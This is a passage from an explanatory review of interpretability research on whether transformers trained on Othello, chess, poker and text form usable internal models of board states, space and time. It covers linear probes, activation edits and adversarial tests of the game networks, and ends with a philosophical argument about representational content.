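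The simpler labels made the network's activations easier to edit. To turn d5 white in the example above, where White is about to move, an experimenter adds the vector for "d5 is mine" to the activations. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases, adding one vector at each layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same result as Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. Nanda and colleagues also tried erasing a disc by adding the vector for "empty". This is a stranger edit, because an Othello square never becomes empty again after it is played, and the transcript still contains the move. The average number of errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

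The new code also revealed some of the steps by which the network builds the board. The network can easily work out which squares are empty, because a square is occupied as soon as its token appears in the list. Attention heads in the first layer pass that information along, and right after this step a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. The network takes longer to work out the colours of the discs. The activations also contain a separate signal for which discs the latest move has flipped. Subtracting that signal for one disc made the network predict moves as if the disc had not flipped, though less cleanly, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49.

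The network can't update the board after each move, as a person following a game would, because that would take about as many layers as there are moves, and it has eight. Instead, it computes the board afresh for every position from the whole list of moves. It is not fully clear how it does this in so few steps, and the signal for flipped discs is one of the few clues.

### Other architectures and other rules

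All of these results come from one small network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the same games, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, whether or not they had first learned ordinary language. They made far more errors with less data. GPT-2 without prior language training chose illegal moves 26.8 per cent of the time after 20,000 random games, 13.6 per cent after 200,000 and 10.4 per cent after two million. Lack of data may therefore explain much of the gap between Li and colleagues' two networks. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard connect this with planning ahead, but predicting a second move is only another next-move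 prediction from a slightly longer game, so the size of the increase is puzzling.

Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network organises its information as a whole. They instead ran pairs of models on the same games and looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to the other's. After the mapping, the similarity ranged from about 70 to 97 per cent. They regard this as much stronger evidence for an internal representation of the board than earlier studies offered.

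It is weaker evidence because similar activations in two networks do not show what the activations have in common. Both networks received the same list of moves, and a shared record of those moves would also produce some similarity. Yuan and Søgaard compared models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games these models still chose illegal moves between 27 and 38 per cent of the time, so what they shared was not mastery of the rules. The study also includes no interventions, so it bears on whether the activations correspond to the board, but not on whether the networks use them. Its firmest result is that learning to play legally does not depend on the details of Othello-GPT's design.

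In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used the same design with invented variants of Othello. They trained networks on a mixture of two games, with 20 million sequences from each and no labels identifying which game a sequence came from. One variant has the same rule for legal moves as ordinary Othello, but when a move traps a long line of discs, only the two at the ends of the line flip. In another, trapped discs are removed from the board, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. The networks learned both games of each pair almost perfectly.

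In ordinary Othello, the list of moves determines the board. When training data mixes games with different rules, the same opening moves can be legal in two games and leave different discs on the board, so the correct state depends on the rules as well as the moves. Chawla and colleagues found that a network trained on two such games represented both boards in largely the same way. When they edited the network's representation of a square in one game using a probe fitted to the other, the edit worked nearly as well as one made with the matching probe.

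The network's codes for ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips differed mainly at squares where the two games were likely to diverge. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers encoded which game was more likely and passed this information on. Before any move had shown which game was being played, the network gave ordinary Othello 48 per cent of the probability it assigned to moves legal in only one of the games. Pushing those components in one direction raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 1 per cent. A similar push to the next most influential attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

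The variant with disappearing discs gave a different result. Its games soon diverge from ordinary Othello, so a long sequence that is legal in both almost certainly comes from the ordinary game. On such sequences, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99 per cent accurate, while a probe for the variant's board was only about 67 per cent accurate. In effect, the network kept an accurate representation of the board for the likelier game, while its representation of the other board degraded.

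Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a copy in which they had shuffled the tokens, so that each square's token stood for a different square. The average cosine similarity between the network's codes for the two boards, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, it was 0.98. Part of that rise comes from the procedure itself, which brought even randomly shuffled codes to 0.68. Yuan and Søgaard give no such comparison for their similarity scores. But when Chawla and colleagues fed the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through, its predictions for the shuffled version were nearly perfect. The code for the board evidently does not depend on which token names which square.

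Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, in one size and always on equal mixtures, so the details of the fourth and fifth layers may not carry over to other networks. The shared code matters more for the premise about correspondence. The networks' states vary with the rules that generated the games, even when the moves are the same, which would not happen if the states only recorded the moves.

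### Flipped discs and late moves

High probe accuracy can overstate what the network has learned, because some of the board is easy to work out directly from the moves. Li and colleagues pointed out that a weighted sum of the input is enough to tell whether a square is empty. An internal record of empty squares would therefore not count as learned under the definition that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025. Disc colours are harder to work out, but many are still trivial because many discs keep the colour they had when they were played.

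Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a baseline that used only who had played each square and how long ago, without computing flips. It got about 80 per cent of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74 per cent on the same games, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for mine and yours got nearly 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between its 81 per cent baseline and a perfect score. As Garg concedes, a baseline that roughly estimated flips would score above 81 per cent. That would shrink the probe's lead, but the estimates would have to be very good to eliminate it.

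The case for the first premise is therefore strong, at least for networks trained on millions of random games. The network does not seem to need to be large. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found linear codes for the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and found that these codes grew stronger with depth.

The premise about use needs more qualification because of what happens late in the game. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. If the network always worked out its moves from the complete board, the board would have to be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the thirtieth move, the order was sometimes reversed, increasingly often as the game went on.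 The pattern persisted when they required the probe to read only 90 per cent of the board correctly, or only the squares that made each move legal. One explanation they offer is that simpler cues suffice on a crowded board, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

The board state still affects late moves. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on positions after move 30, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network seems to have more than one way to predict late moves, and the board state can override the others.

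The network is also least reliable in late positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its most probable move. The total grew over the game and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58. The network also makes more errors after a pass. A player with no legal move has to pass, which changes whose discs count as "mine", but the transcript does not record passes. Garg found that the network's most probable move was legal 99.94 per cent of the time overall and 98.67 per cent after a pass.

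For most of the game, then, Othello-GPT satisfies both premises, because it has a state that corresponds to the board and its predictions depend on that state. It may still use many local rules to get from the board to a move, and satisfying the premises does not settle whether the state counts as a representation.

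## Do chess-playing networks use the board states that can be read from them?

Nanda and colleagues edited the board state of an Othello network trained on random games. Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that the same methods gave poor results on the network trained on human games. Perhaps networks form usable board states only from artificial data that cover a game evenly. Chess is a good test of this because websites hold billions of games between people. It is also more complicated than Othello, with six kinds of piece that each move differently and a rule that a move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack.

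### Stopping in the middle of a move

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games and tested whether it tracks the board without fitting a classifier. Their notation writes each move as two squares, so f1b5 means that the piece on f1 goes to b5. An experimenter can therefore give the network the first square of a move and check which square it predicts next. For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the experimenter adds f1, where White has a bishop that can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicted g1, it would be treating the piece as something other than a bishop, and if it predicted g2, it would be failing to account for the pawn there.

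In positions 51 to 100 moves into a game, the network predicted a legal square 97.7 per cent of the time when the experimenters named the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9 per cent of the time when they named another movable piece. To ask directly where a piece stood, they trained another network on games with a letter for the kind of piece added to 15 per cent of the moves. Given a game and the letter N, for knight, this network had to predict the square of a knight that could move. It was right every time for the kind of piece that moved next in the game and 99.6 per cent of the time for other kinds.

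These answers are the network's own output, so they show that it can use the information, which a probe alone can't show. But the network could produce them without keeping a board. To find a knight, it could search the list of moves for the square where a knight last landed, and do this only when asked. Its predictions do depend on the whole list. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, the share of legal predictions fell from 97.7 to 95.8 per cent. In a network trained on a quarter as many games, the share fell from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent.

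### Removing a piece

Karvonen tested whether the state of the board could be read from two transformers, one with 8 layers and one with 16, trained on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. The input is the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which the networks predict one character at a time. The 8-layer network's moves were legal 99.6 per cent of the time, and the 16-layer network's 99.8 per cent. The networks weren't repeating memorized games, because every game in a sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

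A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which makes 13 possible states. Linear probes correctly identified the state of 99.1 per cent of squares in the smaller network and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained copies. Since a board has 64 squares, even 99.6 per cent accuracy means about one wrong square in every four positions.

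To test whether the networks use this board state, Karvonen removed pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the input unchanged. The network then produced five moves. Without the edit, about 41 per cent of the moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the network moved the missing piece. With the edit, 90.4 per cent were legal in the smaller network and 92.0 per cent in the larger one.

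The edit seems to have done more than suppress moves by the chosen piece. If that were its only effect, the network's other moves should still have been legal on the real board, as nearly all its moves were before the edit. After the edit, only 81.8 per cent of the smaller network's moves and 85.4 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal there. At least 8.6 and 6.6 per cent of the moves, respectively, must therefore have been legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one. Such a move goes to the vacated square or passes through it, as when a queen on d3 moves to c2 after the pawn there has been removed. Suppressing the pawn's moves would not open its square to the queen.

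The edits were somewhat messy, and erasing one pawn left the others less distinct in the probe's reading. But Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, got very similar results from a newer network. The probability it gave to moves that were legal once a piece had been removed was 41.0 per cent without an edit and 88.8 per cent with one. The network's first choice stayed the same 0.05 per cent of the time after these edits, but 98.75 per cent of the time when they added random vectors of the same length instead, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit rather than its size.

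Davis and colleagues also tested moving pieces. After e2e4 d7d5, their network gave 75.8 per cent of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the black pawn on d5. They then edited the activations to move Black's pawns from d5 and e7 to d7 and e5. On that board the e4 pawn can't capture or advance. After the edit, the network gave 76 per cent to a move by the d2 pawn and almost nothing to the e4 pawn.

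### Estimating a player's strength

Karvonen also found that the players' skill can be read from the networks. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a network can lower its loss by estimating how good the players are. Skill was measured by Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 88.6 per cent accuracy on the smaller network and 90.5 per cent on the larger one, compared with about 70 per cent on untrained copies.

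Karvonen then averaged the networks' activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted their average over 2,000 games between weak players, and added the resulting vector to the activations while the networks played. Their opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, which is roughly as strong as a 1300-rated player. The table gives the share of 5,000 games that each network won, with a draw counting as half a win.

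| Network and starting position | No edit (%) | Skill vector added (%) | Skill vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The low win rates after random moves can be explained by the network's training to predict what comes next. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between very weak players, and the probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games that way, so the network should predict weak moves. Adding the skill vector recovered much of the lost strength. Subtracting it is less informative, since many changes can make a network play badly, although Karvonen did check that over 98 per cent of the moves stayed legal.

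### An adversary that provokes illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about decoded boards. They begin with the point that a high rate of legal moves on ordinary test games proves little, because those games resemble the training games. They call a network sound only if its first choice $m(s)$ is legal after every legal sequence of moves $s$ that leaves a legal move to make:

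$m(s) \in W(s)$,

where $W(s)$ is the set of legal continuations.

They trained 24 networks, using four methods on each of six sets of games. Three of the sets contained random games (500,000, two million and ten million), and the other three contained games between people or chess programs. One method was ordinary next-token prediction, and another trained the network to spread probability evenly over all legal tokens. The other two methods repeated these but trained a linear board probe together with the network, which also trains the network to make the board readable. On unseen games, the 24 networks chose legal moves 94.65 to 99.98 per cent of the time.

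An adversary then played White against each network, always making legal moves. For every move open to it, the adversary looked up how the network would reply, and it chose the move after which some illegal reply had the highest probability:

$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$

Here $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability that the network gives to reply $b$ after the adversary plays $a$. The adversary won a game as soon as the network's most probable reply was illegal. Across 1,000 games per network, each starting from an opening in the training data, it won at least 97 per cent of games against every network trained on random games. It won least often against the two networks trained on Lichess games with next-token prediction, at about 39 per cent without the added probe and 35 per cent with it. Those networks seem to resist the adversary partly because the games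 stay close to positions like those in their training data. When the games began with 60 random moves, the adversary won 86 per cent of them against the network without the added probe.

In some of these failures, the network predicted that the game was over when it wasn't, which is odder than predicting an illegal move. The adversary won about half its games this way against the ordinary next-token network trained on ten million random games.

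None of the 24 networks is sound, but an unsound network could still use a board state. Blindfold players keep a board in mind and sometimes lose track of a piece. Even a player who remembers the board perfectly can make an illegal move by overlooking a check. Balogh and Jelasity note that only two of their seven kinds of error clearly come from a wrong board: moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The most common errors were of other kinds, such as choosing a piece that was blocked or that couldn't stop a check.

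### The evidence against a causal role

Balogh and Jelasity have more direct reasons for concluding that decoded boards play no causal role in most of their networks. They fitted their probes to the last layer, $x$, and calculated two gradients there. One, $g_B$, is the direction in which a small change to $x$ would most increase the probe's error about the board. The other, $g_{NT}$, is the direction that would most increase the error in predicting the next token. A small step of size $\epsilon$ along the first direction changes the prediction error by about

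$\epsilon \, (g_{NT} \cdot g_B)$,

which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. The average cosine distance between them, which is 1 for a right angle, lay between 0.966 and 1.000 in all 24 networks. A small change that makes the probe misread the board therefore has almost no effect on the predicted move.

They also built an adversary that steered each game towards positions where the probe misread the board. If the networks chose moves from the board that the probe read, this should have led to many illegal moves. The probe made more errors, but the adversary often did worse than one that played at random. Against the next-token network trained on ten million random games, it won 54 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for the random player. When it provoked illegal moves, the board that the probe read rarely explained them. In the next-token networks with the largest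 training sets, only 14 to 19 per cent of those moves would have been legal on that board.

Most of the jointly trained probes recovered the board state almost perfectly, but the networks trained with them were hardly more sound than the others.

### Where the edits work

All of these probes read the last layer. Karvonen's edits show how much that matters. In the smaller network, Karvonen tried removing a piece at one layer at a time:

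| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board (%) |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7 |
| Second | 23.0 |
| Third | 47.6 |
| Fourth | 73.4 |
| Fifth | 85.5 |
| Sixth | 77.2 |
| Seventh | 56.8 |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5 |

The figure was 41.0 per cent without any edit, so editing the last layer did almost nothing. Editing the fifth layer worked nearly as well as editing several layers at once. In the 16-layer network, the best set of edits stopped two layers before the end.

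Balogh and Jelasity's gradients and Karvonen's edits therefore agree about the last layer, and there is good reason to expect the board state to have no effect there. After the last layer, the network only rescales the activation and takes one weighted sum for each token, which is too little to work out legal moves from a board. For example, c4 has to be empty for a bishop to move from f1 to b5, but it doesn't matter for a rook moving from b1 to b5. A weighted sum gives c4 the same weight in both cases, so an earlier layer has to work out which moves are legal. By the last layer, the board state has already had any effect it will have, but a probe can still read it there because each layer adds to the running total instead of replacing it.

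The Othello networks behave the same way. Li and colleagues' edits failed when they changed only the deepest layers. Chawla and colleagues rotated activations to switch a network to a version of the game with shuffled tokens, and this worked at every layer except the last. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, which tested Othello networks of several sizes, reports that the board code affected moves only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

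Late layers can still carry information that determines the move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Swapping whole activations between two board positions at layer 25 of 28 switched the model to the other position's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. But a whole activation so close to the output may contain the chosen move as well as the board state, so the swap doesn't show that information about the board still affects the move at that layer.

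The adversary aimed at the probe is weak evidence for another reason. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as black or white, whereas Karvonen labelled them by whose turn it was, which suits linear probes better. The probes that Balogh and Jelasity fitted after training got between 82 and 97 per cent of squares right, so even the best of them misread about two squares per board. An adversary that searches for positions where such a probe fails may find ones that the network's middle layers still represent correctly.

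Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations, so their results don't show whether edits to the middle layers would work in their networks. Such edits would probably work in their network trained on Lichess games by ordinary next-token prediction, because Davis and colleagues' network has the same basic design, with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and learned from Lichess games in the same notation. The outcome is harder to guess for the networks trained on random chess games or trained to spread probability over all legal tokens.

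Their other findings do count against the simple view that the network works out a board and then applies the rules of chess to it. Many of the networks suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, even though the rules of chess don't change at that point. This may be partly because these networks learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence and weren't trained on places that late. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks of the LLaMA design, which encodes place differently, and some of these could still make legal moves after move 150. But the LLaMA networks were even less sound overall, so the design of the first 24 doesn't explain most of the failures.

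### Games with hidden cards

In chess and Othello, the moves so far determine the board exactly, but in poker they leave the state of the game uncertain, because each player holds private cards and the next cards are dealt at random. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to fill in missing items in the records of more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine two private cards with cards shared on the table.

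The best possible prediction in such a game averages over the states that the record $h_t$ leaves open:

$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, h_t)\, p(z \mid h_t)$

Here $z$ is a full state of the game, including the hidden cards, and $p(z \mid h_t)$ is the probability of that state given the record. Kamel and colleagues call this distribution the belief state. In chess it puts all the probability on the actual board, but in poker the hidden cards mean that a reasonable belief about the state can differ from the state itself. For example, a player with two aces is right to expect to win, even if an opponent happens to hold better cards.

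Kamel and colleagues tested for both sorts of information. The rank of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, depends only on the visible cards. A linear probe identified it about 80 per cent of the time, and a two-layer probe about 98 per cent. The player's chance of winning also depends on the opponents' hidden cards. A two-layer probe's estimates of this chance had a correlation of 0.59 with the chances calculated by simulation, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. The probes also did best in the earliest layers, where a two-layer probe might do some of the calculation itself from the cards. Even a correct chance of winning, which is a single number, would not show that the network has a distribution over the hidden cards.

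Karvonen's skill vector is better evidence that a network can use an estimate of something hidden. A player's rating isn't given in the moves and can't be worked out exactly from them, so the network can only estimate it. Changing that estimate changes how well the network plays.

### How far the second premise holds for chess

The second premise is that networks use their internal states to make their predictions. The evidence for this is strong for networks trained by next-token prediction on human chess games. Two teams, using different networks and notations, removed a piece from the network's internal board state. In both cases, the share of the network's moves that were legal on the edited board rose from about 41 to about 90 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity's gradients don't contradict this, because they concern a layer where the board state can no longer affect the move. Neither team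 edited networks trained on random chess games, so for those the premise rests mainly on the analogy with Othello.

The board state probably isn't the only thing that determines the moves, and the premise doesn't require it to be. This matters for the dispute with Chemero about explanation. An explanation based only on an accurate board state and the rules of chess would predict legal replies to the adversary's moves, but most of Balogh and Jelasity's networks eventually made illegal ones.

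## Do language models contain maps of space and time?

A usable model of the world inside a language model would give the argument against anti-representationalism a far more general example than the Othello and chess networks do, because language models learn from text about almost everything rather than from a single game. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a model by trying to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models.

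### Coordinates from names

They compiled six lists of names and titles, each entry with a known location or date. They ran every entry through a model and stored the activation at its last token, layer by layer. Then they fitted linear probes by choosing the weights $W$ that minimize

$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one entry, and the matching row of $Y$ holds its true latitude and longitude, or its date. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

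Only the probes were trained on these lists. The language models had already been trained on general text, and fitting the probes did not change the models' weights. If the models had also been trained on the lists, the probes' success would be much weaker evidence of maps in the models.

The table shows the results on entries not used to fit the probes. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

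| List | Entries | $R^2$, 7 billion weights | $R^2$, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

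Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with two layers of weights did little better than linear ones. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before a name lowered the score. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, another family of models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 trained on about seven times as much text. In a follow-up, *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori fitted probes to positions on a three-dimensional globe as well as to latitude and longitude.

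More recent work finds similar structure by other means. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector. The researchers subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, and ranked other texts by how far they lay along the resulting direction. This put American presidents' State of the Union addresses in roughly chronological order, although speeches from neighbouring years also share names and topics. The 2025 post *how does a blind model see the earth* drew maps by asking newer language models whether each point on a grid of coordinates was land or water. Many of the maps show New Zealand as a separate landmass but merge Madagascar with Africa. The maps are drawn from the models' own output, so the models can use at least some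 of the geographical information.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that their probes could succeed without any map in the model. Suppose the model had a separate signal for each country and no finer information about location. A probe could weight each signal by that country's latitude, and would then give every French town the latitude of the centre of France. The model would encode which country a town was in, but only the probe would contain information about where the countries are.

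They therefore left whole countries out of the fitting. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was missing. Leaving out a century hardly changed the error (0.115 versus 0.119). The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the rest but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the models had learned spatial features of their own.

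In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the psychologist Elan Barenholtz applied harder tests to the same places and historical figures. When Barenholtz left one continent at a time out of the probe's training data, $R^2$ for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. Even with every continent included, the probe ordered places within a country poorly, and its predictions there had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. A predictor given only each place's country reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a model that mostly sorts places by country could still score highly on the world list.

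Two other results suggest that the model encodes more than country labels. The probe for American places scored about 0.80 on the same model. Country labels can't help distinguish those places, though signals for individual states might. Barenholtz also removed everything linearly predictable from a place's country from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. This probe ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe probably captured less of the finer layout because getting countries right reduced its total error far more.

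### Text already mirrors geography

The main rival explanation is that the activations do have a map-like structure, but that it comes from how often words appear together in the text. People mention Lyon and Grenoble together more often than Lyon and Osaka. A network that learned only these co-occurrences would give Lyon and Grenoble similar vectors, and a probe could turn such similarities into a map. Researchers recovered the rough relative positions of cities from word statistics as early as 2009. Three years later, Louwerse and Benesh did much the same for the fictional places of Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

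Barenholtz tested this explanation with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. No network processes the name in context. The simplest test averages the vectors of the words in a name. Another uses vectors fitted to Wikipedia articles, with one vector for each place or person. The table compares both kinds of vector with two language models on the entries that have an article vector.

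| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

Word associations clearly account for much of what the probes decode. Barenholtz rightly concludes that accurate decoding cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations in text. But the comparison favors the article vectors. Each vector is already tied to a particular place, whereas a language model has to infer which place a name refers to. The vectors were also fitted to Wikipedia, which supplied the list of places. They match Pythia on $R^2$, but their typical error is twice as large. Barenholtz did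 not test the 70-billion-weight model, on which Gurnee and Tegmark got their best results.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such a map can come from text. They start from the assumption that how often two place names occur together depends, apart from how common each name is, only on the distance between the places:

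$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(d_{ij})$

Here $P_i$ is the frequency of name $i$, $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $C$ is a function of the distance $d_{ij}$. If $C$ were 1 at every distance, the names would occur together only as often as chance predicts. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced items, word vectors learned from such statistics vary in waves across the map. The largest components vary slowly, perhaps rising once from one coast to the other, and smaller components vary over shorter distances. Because the months repeat every year, the two largest components of their vectors are a sine and a cosine of the time of year, which place the twelve months on a circle.

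A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, which is why a linear probe can recover a coordinate from them. If the probe uses $r$ components and the map has $D$ dimensions, the squared error shrinks roughly as

$\varepsilon^2 \sim r^{-1/D}$

On a two-dimensional map, a probe therefore needs four times as many components to halve the squared error. The waves could also be another explanation for Barenholtz's missing continents. A sum of waves fitted to a straight line over one range usually bends away from the line outside that range, so a linear probe could fail on a missing continent even if the vectors laid out the whole world correctly.

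American states are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the pattern for them numerically. The result agreed well with both word vectors and language model activations. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, including the one among major and minor chords, and derives music theory's circle of fifths.

In this account, the world shapes the vectors by affecting what people write. Karkada and colleagues removed every count of two months occurring together from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", that also vary with the season and tie each month to its time of year.

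Colour is a similar case. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared three language models' activations for colour terms with a standard three-dimensional space of perceived colour. Although the models had been trained only on text, terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

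### Do the models use the map?

Static vectors cannot show whether a language model uses the information a probe reads from it. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. In the 7-billion-weight model, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a named work was written in "19", for the model to complete, and held this neuron at different values. Changing the value could change the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

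The evidence about space is weaker. When Gurnee and Tegmark set one space neuron to zero, the predictions that worsened most were climate codes for tropical places. When they set another to zero, the prediction that worsened most was often the word "Europe", after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These neurons may respond to climate or region rather than to position on a map.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, altered the activations for cities in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and asked the models which country each city was in. They moved each activation towards or away from the position that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Moving it away made the answers much less accurate, and moving it closer made them slightly more accurate. A loss of accuracy is less informative than the result of the Othello edits, which made the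 model predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. The equivalent would be to move Lyon to Poland on the decoded map and find that the model now names Polish cities as its neighbours.

Two recent experiments concern spatial language more than stored geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) added vectors for directions such as "right" to a model's activations just before it answered where an object was. The vectors could change the answer, and the paper concluded that the model uses the spatial structure. But an edit so close to the answer might simply make the word "right" more likely. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) took activations from prompts describing a British town as "near" a city and substituted them into prompts that gave a distance.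 The effect was strongest in the early layers, at the token for the number. Longer distances generally gave larger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions. These results are preliminary and concern how the model handles phrases about distance, not where it places the towns.

The evidence for the premise about use is weaker for language models than for board games. Some internal states connected with dates and places affect the output, but none of these experiments shows that a model uses a map of space or time.

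### When Poland moves its capital

Even a demonstrated use would leave open what the model was using. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this problem for models that receive and produce only text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a structural correspondence, a mapping that preserves relations, could give such models content about the world. (Williams wrongly describes Gurnee and Tegmark's language models as trained on their lists, but the argument does not depend on that.)

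On the theories Williams considers, a correspondence can help give a state content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's success depends on the match. If activations match the statistics of text, and those statistics match geography, then the activations will match geography too, even if only the match with text affects how well the model performs.

Williams illustrates the difference with an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people still write that the capital is Warsaw because the news spreads slowly. A language model trained before the change also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because the text has not changed. An internal state that pairs Poland with Warsaw would likewise be wrong about the country but right about the text.

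Williams holds that a model's task depends on what its training rewarded. Next-token training rewards predicting the token that came next in the text, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Many chatbots are then trained further using people's ratings of their answers, which Williams thinks can give a model the task of producing true answers. Gurnee and Tegmark tested base models, which had not had this further training.

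The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the raters in the example may not have heard about Kraków either, in which case they would reward "Warsaw". Their ratings depend on what they believe, much as text depends on what its writers believe. Williams can reply that raters at least try to reward answers for being true, whereas next-token training never rewards a prediction for being true.

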